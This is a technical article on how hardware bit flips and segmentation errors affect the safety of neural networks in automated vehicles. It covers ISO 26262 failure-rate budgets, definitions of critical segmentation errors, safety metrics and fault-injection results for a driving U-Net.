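The limit covers all hardware whose failure could violate the safety goal, including the camera, the computer, the cables and the brake control, so the network's memory gets only a share. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* gives an example in which one control unit takes 3 FIT, leaving 7 of the 10 for the rest of the hardware. Small parts also count towards the limit. Texas Instruments (2021) estimates that its TCAN1167-Q1, a chip that connects a control unit to the car's data network, has a raw failure rate of 19.31 FIT, of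 which 3.67 FIT could violate a safety goal. Three such chips without further protection would exceed the 10 FIT limit for ASIL D.

### A budget for the weights

The U-Net of Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues has 31.14 million parameters. For its memory, they assume 20 upsets per billion hours in each megabit, or 20 FIT per megabit. If every parameter takes 8 bits, the sum is short:

31.14 million × 8 bits ≈ 249 megabits

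249 megabits × 20 FIT per megabit ≈ 4,980 FIT

This is about 5 upsets per million hours. A computer running continuously would go 23 years, on average, before a bit of the weights flipped. Yet the rate is nearly 500 times the ASIL D limit. If the weights were allotted the entire 10 FIT, at most 10 of the 4,980 upsets per billion hours, or about 0.2%, could be both dangerous and undetected. With a more realistic share of 1 FIT, the limit would be about 0.02%, or one upset in 5,000.

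The same sum for the four versions of the network shows how much compression changes:

| Version of the U-Net | Weight memory (megabits) | Upsets (FIT) | Largest dangerous, undetected share for 10 FIT | For 100 FIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | 996 | 19,930 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Original, 8-bit | 249 | 4,980 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Pruned, 32-bit | 9.9 | 198 | 5% | 50% |
| Pruned, 8-bit | 2.5 | 50 | 20% | no limit |

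Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues keep the biases at 32 bits even in the 8-bit versions, but there are too few biases to change the totals much.

Pruning makes the FIT limits easier to meet, but it doesn't improve the single-point fault metric, which is a ratio and so doesn't change when the memory shrinks. The pruned 8-bit network meets the 100 FIT limit even if every upset is dangerous, and the 10 FIT limit if at most 20% are. At ASIL D, however, the metric allows only 1% of the safety-related failure rate to violate the safety goal directly. Judged on its own, the pruned network would have to keep dangerous, undetected upsets to 1%. Engineers calculate the metric over all the hardware behind a safety goal, so better-protected parts can compensate for a weak one, but a design should not rely on the full 20%. For the original 8-bit network, the 10 FIT limit remains stricter than the metric.

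Assuming a default share of safe faults is not enough to meet these figures. Texas Instruments' safety calculations assume that 50% of transient faults in memory and digital logic are safe. For the original 8-bit network, that leaves about 2,490 FIT, 249 times the ASIL D limit. The team needs evidence that the network tolerates almost all flipped bits, a mechanism that detects or corrects them, or both. A later section explains how engineers measure the coverage of such mechanisms.

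In a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, about 5 cars a day have an upset in the original network's 8-bit weights. With the pruned 8-bit network, the fleet has about one upset every 20 days. The ASIL D limit allows the whole braking function one violation every 100 days across the same fleet.

### A rate a million times too high

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues' 2024 preprint, which supplies the inputs for this calculation, gives 5 upsets per hour for the unpruned network and 0.05 per hour for the pruned one. For those inputs, both rates are a million times too high and should be per million hours. Because of this error, the preprint also says the unpruned network would accumulate 1,000 upsets in 8.3 days, when it would take about 23,000 years.

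The preprint's introduction cites a 10% chance of at least one flipped bit per month in a typical network of more than 10 million parameters. That figure should have raised doubts about a rate of five upsets an hour, which would add up to 3,600 a month.

The paper also appeared in the *Journal of Systems Architecture* in September 2024. The journal abstract gives no upset rate, so anyone quoting one should first check the full text there. The error does not affect the paper's fault-injection results, because the researchers flipped those bits on purpose and the results did not depend on the natural upset rate.

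### What the sum leaves out

The figure of 20 FIT per megabit is uncertain. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues base it on data from the manufacturer AMD-Xilinx, which puts recent FPGAs in the tens of FIT per megabit. Their introduction also quotes a probability of 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ that a bit of static memory flips in one nanosecond, which equals about 4,800 FIT per megabit, 240 times as much. At that rate, the original 8-bit network would have about 1.2 upsets per thousand hours, and to meet the target, at most one in 120,000 could be dangerous and undetected. A project has to use the rate for its own memory chips and account for where the vehicle will operate. Texas Instruments calculates with the neutron flux at sea level in New York, and a car in the mountains is exposed to more.

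The sum also counts only stored weights and omits the feature maps, which can take more space. At the 3840 by 2160 pixels of the MLPerf Automotive test, 32 full-size feature maps hold 265 million values, more than eight times the U-Net's parameter count. A bit flip in a feature map matters only if it occurs after the processor writes the value and before it reads it for the last time, so the raw bit count overstates the danger.

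On an FPGA, bits can also flip in the configuration memory, which determines how the chip's circuits are connected. A flipped bit there can turn a multiplier into a circuit that computes something else until the chip reloads its configuration. Flip-flops, which hold single bits inside the circuits, can flip too. Permanent faults, such as broken transistors, cause further failures. The 4,980 FIT is therefore only one memory's contribution to the computer's failure rate.

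### One failure per 10,000 hours

*China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a September report in German from the Chinese broadcaster CRI, describes a new international standard on AI safety in cars that China initiated and that Chinese and American experts lead together. In the report, Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, calls the failure rate one of the most important measures for autonomous driving and gives a very different limit, one incident per 10,000 operating hours. The standard is supposed to divide this allowance among AI subsystems in different scenarios.

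One failure per 10,000 hours is 100,000 FIT in the units of ISO 26262, or 10,000 times the ASIL D limit. It is also lax by the standards of other industries. The comparison in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* puts the weakest level of IEC 61508 at about one failure per 100,000 hours. The only level it lists at one per 10,000 hours is a lower one for air-traffic-management systems.

The two numbers almost certainly measure different things. The 10 FIT figure covers only violations of one safety goal by random hardware faults, so it excludes every mistake the network makes on working hardware. Li says the new standard addresses both system failures and inadequate performance of the AI, so its rate presumably includes cases like the grey coat labelled as asphalt. Such mistakes are probably far more common than dangerous bit flips, so a limit that covers them has to be higher.

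Li is less clear about what counts as an incident. A million cars driven for an hour a day would be allowed 100 incidents a day. If each one were a car running into a pedestrian, no regulator could accept the limit. If an incident is any time the AI gives a wrong output and another part of the car has to correct for it, 100 a day might be tolerable, provided the other part works. Until the drafters define the word, the number is little help in judging how safe a car would be.

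Setting a target for the whole function and dividing it is a sound idea that predates Li's proposal. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) notes that safety standards give no probabilistic targets for software, because software fails systematically rather than at random. But software mistakes still contribute to the failure rate that people on the road experience. The paper therefore proposes using the target for the complete safety function to derive one for a component built from data, such as a segmentation network.

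Even with a limit like Li's, a car would still need the hardware target. A computer whose faults caused a dangerous failure every 20,000 hours would use only half of Li's allowance, but its failure rate would be 5,000 times the ASIL D limit.

### From hours to frames

Developers test networks on images, so they may want to know what an hourly target means per frame. At 30 frames a second, a network processes 108,000 frames an hour. If every frame were a separate chance to fail, the targets would translate as follows:

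| Target | Failures per hour | Failures per frame | One failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL D, 10 FIT | 10⁻⁸ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10.8 trillion frames |
| ASIL B and C, 100 FIT | 10⁻⁷ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.08 trillion frames |
| Li's limit | 10⁻⁴ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.08 billion frames |

By this calculation, a network that got 99.9% of frames right would fail 108 times an hour, or once every 33 seconds. At 99.9999%, it would still fail about once every nine hours.

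One bad frame seldom makes the car fail. Hazard analysis sets a fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can last before it leads to the hazardous event. If that interval is 0.2 seconds, the car can tolerate up to six bad frames in a row. Multiplying per-frame error rates underestimates the probability of a longer run, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene and their errors are not independent. A network that misses a grey coat in one frame will probably miss it in the next nine, and a weight corrupted by a bit flip stays corrupted until the computer reloads it. With an error rate of 0.1% per frame, multiplying would give ten consecutive misses a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which would make the car look safer than any standard requires.

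Pixel accuracy is even further from a failure rate, because it has no unit of time and depends on the choice of test images. The original U-Net labels about 97% of pixels correctly. Treating the remaining 3% as a failure rate per frame would give more than 3,000 failures an hour. That figure is meaningless because most of the wrong pixels may lie along the edges of trees and buildings, or they could cover every pedestrian in the test images.

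To convert test results into a rate per hour, engineers need to know how often the car meets the situation in which a mistake is dangerous. For hazards under ISO 21448, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the probability of a hazardous scenario as the probability of the relevant conditions multiplied by the probability of hazardous behaviour in those conditions. If a car meets a pedestrian in its lane once every 10 hours, and its network misses one such pedestrian in 1,000 for long enough to be dangerous, there is one dangerous miss per 10,000 hours, which is Li's limit. In a depot where a van meets someone once every 1,000 hours, the same network would produce one dangerous miss per million hours.

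For the car in town to have only one dangerous miss in 100 million hours, the network could miss only one pedestrian in 10 million. No ordinary test set contains that many encounters. A later section calculates how many hours of driving it would take to demonstrate such a rate.

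## Which segmentation errors are dangerous

A classifier that names the one object in a picture is either right or wrong, but a segmentation network labels about two million pixels in a 1024 by 2048 image, and thousands of those labels can change without affecting the car. The failure budget for the U-Net's weights allowed at most 0.2% of upsets to be both dangerous and undetected. Engineers can't use that figure until they decide which label changes are dangerous. Turco, Fezza and colleagues (2025), in *APSS Metrics for Fault Detection*, point out that the field has no shared definition of a critical error in segmentation, which makes studies hard to compare.

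### Competing definitions

Fault studies usually run the network on the same image with and without the fault, then compare the two segmentation maps. The strictest rule counts any changed pixel as an error. This rule is easy to check and catches every change, but it doesn't distinguish one wrong pixel in the sky from a child missing from the segmentation map.

If a network is used only to find the road, engineers may tolerate losing 1 to 2% of road pixels. The next program fits a smooth road model to the pixels labeled as road and discards those that don't fit, so a few wrong pixels do little harm.

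Other rules use overlap. Turco and colleagues describe one from Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez (2023) that classifies a fault by how much it lowers mIoU. A fall of up to 5% is "accepted", 5 to 10% is a "warning", and anything larger is critical.

The most detailed scheme comes from Burel, Evans and Anghel. Iurada, Cavagnero and colleagues (2024), in *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, use it with four categories:

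- Masked: the network's raw class scores are identical, bit for bit.
- No impact: the scores differ, but every pixel keeps its label.
- Tolerable: less than 1% of pixels change label, and no class appears in the map or disappears from it.
- Critical: everything else.

The choice of rule greatly changes the results. Iurada and colleagues injected faults into the feature maps of an unprotected DeepLabV3 network on Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images. About 1.3% of the faults were masked, 0.6% had no impact, 75.1% were tolerable and 23.1% were critical. If any changed pixel counted as an error, the share of harmful faults would be 98%. Neither figure can be used in the budget for the weights, because these faults corrupted whole rows, columns or blocks of a feature map, which is much harsher than most single flipped bits.

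None of these rules detects a mistake that the network also makes without the fault, because the reference is the network's own fault-free output. If the network overlooks a pedestrian both with and without the fault, the fault counts as having no impact under these rules.

### Five errors under the same rules

In a 1024 by 2048 image, 1% is about 21,000 pixels. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall covers at most 4,000 pixels, or 0.2% of the image. With a camera focal length of 2,250 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 100 pixels tall from 38 metres away. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than three seconds.

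The table applies the rules to five errors in a made-up scene with ten classes. Road covers 700,000 pixels, pavement 150,000 and cars 100,000. The fault-free map is assumed to be perfect, and the limit for changed road pixels is 2%.

| Error | Pixels changed | Road rule | mIoU rule | Four-part scheme | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two pedestrians becomes road | 0.2% | passes (0.6%) | warning (5.1%) | tolerable | may hit the pedestrian |
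| The only pedestrian becomes road | 0.2% | passes (0.6%) | critical (10.1%) | critical | may hit the pedestrian |
| The only pedestrian becomes a car | 0.2% | passes (0%) | critical (10.4%) | critical | still finds its lane blocked |
| Both kerb edges move 22 pixels inwards over 500 rows | 1.05% | fails (3.1%) | accepted (1.6%) | critical | keeps slightly further from the kerb |
| A false car appears 100 metres ahead on a motorway | 0.07% | passes (0.2%) | accepted (0.2%) | tolerable | may brake hard in fast traffic |

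The first two rows show the main weakness of the four-part scheme. The car is in equal danger of hitting the missed pedestrian in both cases, but the error counts as critical only if nobody else is in view. If the image contained six such pedestrians, the map could miss five and the error would still count as tolerable, because it would change 20,000 pixels and leave the person class in place. A few pixels labelled "person" on a distant poster would also keep the class present. Conversely, one stray pixel labelled "train" makes a map critical if it contained no train before.

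The result of the mIoU rule depends on how many classes the scene contains. Cityscapes networks normally use 19 classes. If all 19 were present, missing one of the two pedestrians would lower mIoU by 2.7% instead of 5.1%, and the error would be rated "accepted" instead of "warning".

A blurred kerb edge can exceed the 1% limit because edges are long. At 10 metres, 22 pixels correspond to about 10 centimetres. An error of that size hardly matters to a car in the middle of its lane, but it matters more to a delivery robot driving along the edge of the pavement, especially if road is labelled as pavement.

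Turco and colleagues tested such rules against human judgement. They flipped the most significant bit of one weight at a time in Fast-SCNN, a small segmentation network, and labelled 68,001 of the resulting segmentation maps by hand. They called a map critical if every pixel had the same class, if a large continuous region was wrong, or if a continuous region of people or vehicles had the wrong label. Under the last condition, the map with the vanished pedestrian would be critical however small the pedestrian was in the image.

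About 88% of the maps were critical. The 1% pixel rule missed only 0.03% of these, or about 18 maps, but it wrongly flagged 11% of the tolerable ones, or about 900. A rule based on mIoU wrongly flagged only about 15 tolerable maps but missed about 360 critical ones. For a safety check, the pixel rule's mistakes are preferable. However, 43% of the maps consisted of a single class, usually road, which any sensible rule catches. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how either rule handles one missing person in an otherwise normal scene.

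### Missed obstacles and false ones

A false negative is a real object that the network misses, and a false positive is an object it reports where none exists. The harm each causes depends on what the machine does with the output. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) concerns a device that warns blind or distracted pedestrians of obstacles. A false alarm causes a needless vibration, but if the device misses an obstacle, the user can walk into it. The paper therefore uses recall, the share of real obstacles the device announces, as the measure of safety.

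This reasoning doesn't carry over to a motorway, where a false obstacle can make the car brake in front of a lorry. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, propose a separate measure for each kind of error. Both start from the braking needed to avoid the object. For a stationary object in the car's path, the formula is

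a = v² / (2 · (R − v · t))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the delay before the brakes act, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The false car in the table, 100 metres ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h, would call for 7.3 m/s², which is close to emergency braking.

For a false positive, Kaul and colleagues multiply the average braking demand by the time the false object persists to get the speed the car would lose by braking unnecessarily. In one recording, a tracking program reported a non-existent object 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. No single frame required more than gentle braking, but the car would have lost 26 km/h in total.

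Kaul and colleagues measure a false negative by the highest braking demand during the miss. For the pedestrian 38 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, the demand is 2.8 m/s² at the start. If the network misses the pedestrian for one second, it rises to 4.8 m/s². After two seconds it is about 15 m/s², well beyond the 10 m/s² they take as the limit for a car.

### One frame or every frame

The braking figures also show why it matters how long a fault lasts. A flipped bit in a feature map may remove the pedestrian for a single frame. At 30 frames a second, this raises the braking demand from 2.83 to 2.87 m/s², and the car can brake normally on the next image. If this was the only pedestrian in view, the error is still critical under the four-part scheme.

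A flipped bit in a stored weight can remove one of two pedestrians from the segmentation map of every frame. Each map is tolerable under the four-part scheme, even though the car may never brake.

A better rule would therefore evaluate errors over a sequence of frames, with a limit set by the fault-tolerant time interval. If that interval allows six bad frames, an error that hides an obstacle for seven frames is dangerous, however few pixels it covers. Averaging over several frames would help against the short fault but not against the fault in the weights.

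### Measures that try to track danger

The simplest improvement is to count objects instead of pixels. An engineer might count a pedestrian as found if at least half of the pedestrian's pixels have the right label. If the model misses one of two pedestrians, recall drops from 100% to 50%, whatever the size of the image. Each class has to be counted separately. *ROD-Dataset* reports that people and cars make up 36% of the objects in its test images, so a detector can have high overall recall even if it misses every fire hydrant.

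Recall gives a pedestrian on the far pavement the same weight as one directly in front of the vehicle, which is why many researchers weight errors by their relevance. *What Does Really Count* (Breitenstein, 2023) gave each pixel a weight and calculated a weighted IoU. *IDD-AW* (Shaik, 2024) introduced Safe mIoU, which penalises a confusion more heavily the further apart the two classes lie in a tree of related classes. The same trained networks scored lower on Safe mIoU than on ordinary mIoU. The new measure helps in choosing a network only if it also ranks the networks differently and that ranking is a better guide to safety.

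Calim, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation*, found a different order. They want to guide blind pedestrians along pavements by phone camera, and their first author is blind. The error they worry about most is road labelled as pavement, since it tells the user that a dangerous surface is safe. They compared four trained networks on 281 test images:

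| Network | mIoU | Road-as-Sidewalk Error Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, chosen for accuracy | 0.715 | 0.097 |
| UPerNet, chosen for balance | 0.714 | 0.084 |
| SegFormer | 0.699 | 0.099 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 0.690 | 0.079 |

The network with the lowest mIoU made the fewest dangerous confusions. The two UPerNet versions have the same design but differ in the order of two extra training stages, one with synthetic images and one with automatically labelled photographs. Their mIoU is nearly equal, but the balanced version has a 13% lower rate of dangerous confusions.

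The error rate is also flawed, because a network can lower it by rarely predicting pavement. In one training comparison, the rate fell from 0.102 to 0.087 while pavement IoU dropped from 0.857 to 0.506. Calim and colleagues rightly do not call this a safety improvement. They also describe their safety measures as proxies, since no blind user has yet walked with the system.

Weighting by time to collision gave a less interesting result in a test on drones. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SkyShield*, divide the space in front of a simulated drone into half-metre cubes and have a network label each one. Their measure, KAR-mIoU, multiplies each wrong cube by

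p = 1 + 2 · e^(−0.5 · T)

where T is the cube's distance divided by the drone's speed, in seconds. Beyond five seconds, p is simply 1. An error one second away counts 2.2 times and an error four seconds away 1.3 times.

Gao and colleagues tested four versions of one network on 3,800 frames, and KAR-mIoU ranked them in the same order as mIoU. The weakest version scored 15.0 on KAR-mIoU and 25.1 on mIoU, mostly because mIoU includes free space, which the network labels almost perfectly, and KAR-mIoU leaves it out. Without free space, the weakest version's mIoU would be 15.9, so the time weighting accounts for less than one point of the gap. KAR-mIoU also uses distance in any direction, so a wall beside the drone counts as much as a wall at the same distance ahead. Gao and colleagues chose this because a drone can drift sideways, but it would suit a car badly.

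Other recent measures evaluate detected objects instead of labelled pixels. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) combines an object's speed, direction, distance, size and potential collision damage into one score. *EPSM* (2025) adds lane detection errors and sorts the result into five grades from "insufficient" to "very good", but states that the score cannot guarantee a safe vehicle. A single number makes systems easier to compare, but good lane detection can offset a missed cyclist unless the formula prevents it.

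The most direct way to judge whether an error is dangerous is to check whether it changes what the planner does. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) probes a planner with hypothetical objects to find where an object would affect the car's decision. On frames that require braking, the paper then checks whether the detector has found the object that makes braking necessary. In recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the first detection pass found this object in 84.8% of such frames. With the same detector and recordings, doubling the car's assumed speed lowered the figure to 71.6%. A faster car has to brake for objects further away, so more of the detector's misses affect the decision to brake.

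### Specifying the vehicle or the component

That result is the best argument for defining danger at vehicle level. Whether a missed pedestrian leads to a collision depends on the car's speed, path and brakes, and on whether radar has detected the same person. A measure calculated from the segmentation map alone includes none of these factors. A vehicle-level definition also connects directly to the safety goals of ISO 26262. Simulations support the argument too. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) found that missed and phantom objects made collisions at a junction more likely, while one kind of position error only reduced the distance between vehicles.

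The practical objection is that a company that sells a segmentation network, or a chip to run it, may not know which car will use it. If an error can be called dangerous only in the context of a whole vehicle, the company can't write a requirement, test against it or state a failure rate. Any result would also become invalid with the next update to the planner. Researchers who compare millions of segmentation maps in a fault study can't simulate a drive for each one.

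A supplier can decide which segmentation errors are dangerous before the car is finished by stating assumptions about how the car will be used and deriving requirements from them. The carmaker later checks that the assumptions hold. ISO 26262 allows this for parts developed without a particular vehicle in mind, which it calls safety elements out of context. For a car at up to 50 km/h with a fault-tolerant time interval of 0.2 seconds, a requirement might read: "No pedestrian within 40 metres and in the planned path may be labelled mostly as road for more than six consecutive frames at 30 frames per second." A second requirement would limit how long a false obstacle may remain in the lane. The supplier can test both on segmentation maps and recorded paths. If the carmaker raises the top speed to 100 km/h, 40 metres is no longer enough and the supplier has to recalculate.

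A component measure also needs evidence that it predicts what happens to the vehicle. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this for networks that draw boxes around objects. The paper's measure requires the predicted box to cover the real object as seen from the car and to be no further away than the object. A box that places a truck two metres too close therefore scores better than one that places it two metres too far away. In simulated driving, mean average precision, the usual measure for detectors, had an absolute correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate. The standard nuScenes score reached 0.81, and the same score combined with the paper's measure reached 0.93.

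So a measure that uses no information about the planner can still track collisions closely, and the reply to the objection is sound in principle. The equivalent experiment is still needed for segmentation under hardware faults. Liao and colleagues compared detectors by their ordinary mistakes, whereas a hardware fault can corrupt whole stripes of a segmentation map or label all of it as road. A measure that predicts collisions well for ordinary mistakes may predict them poorly for hardware faults.

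## How one flipped bit changes a segmentation map

Flipping one bit in a stored parameter usually leaves the segmentation map almost unchanged, but there are a few bits where a single flip can ruin the whole map. Which bits are dangerous depends on the number format, the parameter's value and its place in the network. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues worked this out for their driving U-Net by flipping 155,000 bits, one at a time.

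### The experiment

The U-Net labels hyperspectral images, in which each pixel records many narrow bands of light instead of just red, green and blue. The researchers flipped a bit in software, ran the damaged network on ten test images that represent the range of driving conditions in their dataset, and compared its segmentation maps with those of the undamaged network.

They divided the parameters into 100 sets. Each layer's weights form one set and its biases another, and each batch-normalisation step adds a set of scale factors (γ) and a set of offsets (β). They made 1,550 flips in each set. The main experiment covered only bits 20 to 31, because a trial round over all 32 bits had shown that the others were not worth testing. They then repeated the work on a pruned network, an 8-bit network and one that was both pruned and 8-bit.

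*Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) defines the error rate as the share of pixels whose label changes, so 100% means that a single flip changed the label of every pixel. Like any pixel count, this measure gives little weight to a missing pedestrian. The paper's ten images are also too few to show how often a rare object disappears.

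The six biases of the last layer received as many flips as layers with millions of weights. But radiation strikes bits at random, so most real upsets land in the largest sets of parameters. The averages therefore show how sensitive each kind of parameter is, but they don't give the probability that a random upset does harm.

### Why bit 30 is dangerous

A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign in bit 31, an eight-bit exponent E in bits 30 to 23 and a fraction in bits 22 to 0. For ordinary numbers, the value is

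± (1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 127)

Bit 30 is the highest bit of the exponent and is worth 128. Changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An exponent of 11111111 is reserved for infinity if the fraction is zero and for "not a number" (NaN) otherwise.

| Stored number | Exponent | Exponent after the flip | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 01111011 | 11111011 | 3.4 × 10³⁷ |
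| 0.5 | 01111110 | 11111110 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 1 | 01111111 | 11111111 | infinity |
| 1.5 | 01111111 | 11111111 | NaN |
| 2.5 | 10000000 | 00000000 | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ |

NaN normally marks the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN. Each convolution sums values from all its input feature maps, so one map full of NaNs fills every map in the next layer with NaNs and soon ruins the whole image.

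More than 99.9% of the U-Net's parameters are smaller than 2 in magnitude. Their bit 30 is 0, so flipping it can only make them larger. Bit 29 is already 1 in parameters of ordinary size. Flipping it from 0 to 1 would also be disastrous, because that multiplies a number by about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. But flipping it from 1 to 0 turns 0.5 into 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰, which is practically zero, and the network usually still works without one weight.

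Flipping a lower exponent bit does damage mainly when that bit is the only 0 below bit 30. For example, one output bias in the pruned network is about 0.107, with the exponent 01111011. Flipping the 0 in bit 25 multiplies the bias by 16, to 1.7, which is enough to change the label wherever two classes have similar scores.

The effect of a flip also depends on the range of normal values in the layer. In one decoder layer of the pruned network, a flip in bit 27 raises four of the 26 biases from about 0.00002 to between 1 and 2, and the error rate has a clear peak at that bit. Another layer has ten such biases but no more errors, because its normal values range from about −9 to 7 instead of −3.4 to 4.9, so an extra 1 or 2 makes less difference. *TreeFI* (2026) uses the dependence on the stored value to plan fault tests, grouping the values in each layer that respond alike to a given flip.

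### From a wrong parameter to a wrong map

The scale factors of batch normalisation are the most sensitive parameters in the U-Net. Each γ multiplies every value in a feature map, and in the original network all of them lie between 0.1 and 2. Flipping bit 30 turns a γ between 1 and 2 into NaN and makes a γ below 1 enormous. Batch normalisation then divides the enormous result by the square root of the variance, which is usually much smaller than 1, so the value exceeds the largest number the format can hold and becomes infinite.

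An exception in the pruned network supports this explanation. Some scale factors in its seventh batch-normalisation layer lie between 2 and 3, so their bit 30 is already 1 and their bits 26 to 29 are 0. Flips in bit 30 cause fewer errors in this layer than in the others, while flips in bits 26 to 29 cause more.

ReLU stops many errors because it replaces negative values with zero. If a flip turns a bias of −0.2 into −6.8 × 10³⁷, batch normalisation keeps the minus sign and ReLU outputs 0. The network loses one feature map, but the others still work. But the same flip turns a bias of +0.2 into +6.8 × 10³⁷, which batch normalisation enlarges to infinity, and ReLU lets it through.

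The share of positive biases in a layer is therefore a good guide to its error rate. In the original network, 30 of the 32 biases in the last decoder layer before the output are positive, compared with 6 of 64 in the fourth encoder layer. Biases in the decoder are more sensitive overall. The share of positive biases doesn't predict the error rate perfectly, because a blank feature map can also change labels, and because a later layer may multiply a huge positive value by a negative weight, and ReLU then sets the negative result to zero.

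Flips in weights, by contrast, do more harm in the encoder than in the decoder. An error in the first encoder layers has a short path to the output through the skip connections. It also passes through the deeper layers, where each batch normalisation can enlarge it. The first five convolutions also have larger weights than the rest of the encoder, so flipping bit 30 in one of these weights produces a value closer to infinity.

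The deepest layers hold most of the parameters but barely affect the output, because their weights are so small that they pass on little of what they receive. The layers are still needed, since shallower networks with fewer filters performed considerably worse after training. Small weights also shrink most errors almost to nothing, but a flipped bit can turn a scale factor close to 1 into NaN, which stays NaN when multiplied by any weight.

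The scale factors, which are the most dangerous parameters to corrupt, are rare. The layer widths imply about 6,000 of them among 31.14 million parameters, so about one random upset in 166,000 would hit bit 30 of a scale factor. That is 0.0006% of upsets, far less than the 0.05% allowed in the failure-rate budget for the original 32-bit network. Dangerous flips in weights and biases add to that 0.0006%.

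### Predicting the damage in the last layer

The last layer is simple enough that the effect of a flip can be predicted without running the network. It adds a bias to each of the six class scores, and each pixel is assigned the class with the highest score. The scores range from about −6.8 to 11.8, while all six biases are smaller than 1 in magnitude. Reversing a bias's sign therefore makes little difference, but flipping its bit 30 makes it large enough to decide the result for every pixel.

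The flipped bit makes a positive bias so large that every pixel gets that bias's class, which changes every pixel that had another label. It makes a negative bias so low that no pixel gets its class, which changes only the pixels that had that label.

| Class | Bias | After flipping bit 30 | Pixels that change label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.85 | never wins | 0% |
| 1 | 0.32 | always wins | 55.09% |
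| 2 | −0.03 | never wins | 4.41% |
| 3 | 0.04 | always wins | 73.05% |
| 4 | −0.17 | never wins | 7.47% |
| 5 | 0.11 | always wins | 83.73% |

If a flip is equally likely to hit each bias, the expected error rate is

(0 + 55.09 + 4.41 + 73.05 + 7.47 + 83.73) / 6 = 37.29%

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues measured 34%. They attribute the gap to chance, since the random flips did not hit the six biases equally often. The sample size supports this explanation. With 1,550 flips spread over 12 bit positions, only about 129 hit bit 30. Individual results can range from 0 to 84%, so an average over 129 flips has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Testing each of the 72 different faults in the set (six biases times 12 bits) once would have given an exact answer with far fewer runs.

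Each percentage in the formula is the probability that the undamaged network predicts the class if the bias is negative, or that it predicts some other class if the bias is positive. The paper mistakenly applies the first definition to both. With the corrected definition, the six classes' shares of the image add up to 100%, as they should.

Class 1 covers about 45% of the pixels. If the classes are numbered in the order in which the paper lists its results, class 1 is road. One flipped bit in the bias for that class would then make the network label the entire image as road, including any pedestrian, in every frame until the computer reloads the parameter.

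### What 8-bit numbers change

An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so it cannot become infinite or NaN. If a weight of 0.54 is stored as 54, flipping its highest bit gives −74, or −0.74, which is wrong but still a normal size for a weight. In the 8-bit version of the original network, bit flips in the weights hardly affected the output unless they were in the first layer.

The biases are the weak point of the quantised network. The quantisation software stores them as 32-bit integers because the network is more sensitive to errors in them. In the layers that matter, few biases need more than about 17 bits, so the upper bits mostly repeat the sign. A flip in bit 20 turns a bias of 300 into 1,048,876. Flips below bit 9 caused no errors and flips below bit 13 caused very few, while flips above bit 16 caused large ones. Flips in encoder biases now do more harm than flips in decoder biases because,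 without infinities, the main factor is how early an error enters the network. Flips in the deepest layers cause no errors.

The prediction for the last layer also works here for flips in bits 17 to 30, where the calculated error rate is 37.06% and the measured rate was 37.64%. It fails for the sign bit. Flipping that bit turns a positive bias into a hugely negative one and vice versa, so the expected error rate is 62.94%, but the group measured 88%, and 93% in the pruned version. The group again attributes the difference to the uneven spread of flips over the six biases, but this time chance is a poor explanation. About 48 of 1,550 flips would hit the sign bit, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, while the gaps are 25 and 30 points.

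Overflow could explain the difference, although the paper does not test for it. A bias of 2,355 with its sign bit flipped is −2,147,481,293, which is 2,355 above the lowest number a 32-bit integer can hold. If the rest of the score is −5,000, the sum falls below that limit and may wrap around to a large positive number. The class would then win at pixels where it should lose, and vice versa, which would bring the error rate close to 100%.

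In the 8-bit versions, the group changed only weights and biases, not the scale factors that convert integers back into real numbers. A random upset will seldom hit a scale factor because there are few of them, but a flipped bit in one can rescale a whole layer, much like the conversion mistake that wrote 0.1 instead of 0.01.

### What pruning changes

Pruning 99% of a segmentation network's parameters made the average bit flip more harmful in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025). The mean error rate of the 32-bit network rose from 4.21% to 6.16%, and for flips in bit 30 alone it rose from about 35% to 51%. The encoder layers that lost the most filters had the largest increases. The error rate rose because pruning removed many irrelevant weights in which flips did little harm, and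 not because the remaining weights grew larger.

The group injected up to 2,000 random flips at once into the 8-bit versions of both networks and found the original far more robust at equal numbers of flips. This doesn't show which network would fail more often on the road, because the pruned network's smaller memory collects fewer upsets. A fair comparison would set 1,000 flips in the original against 10 in the pruned one.

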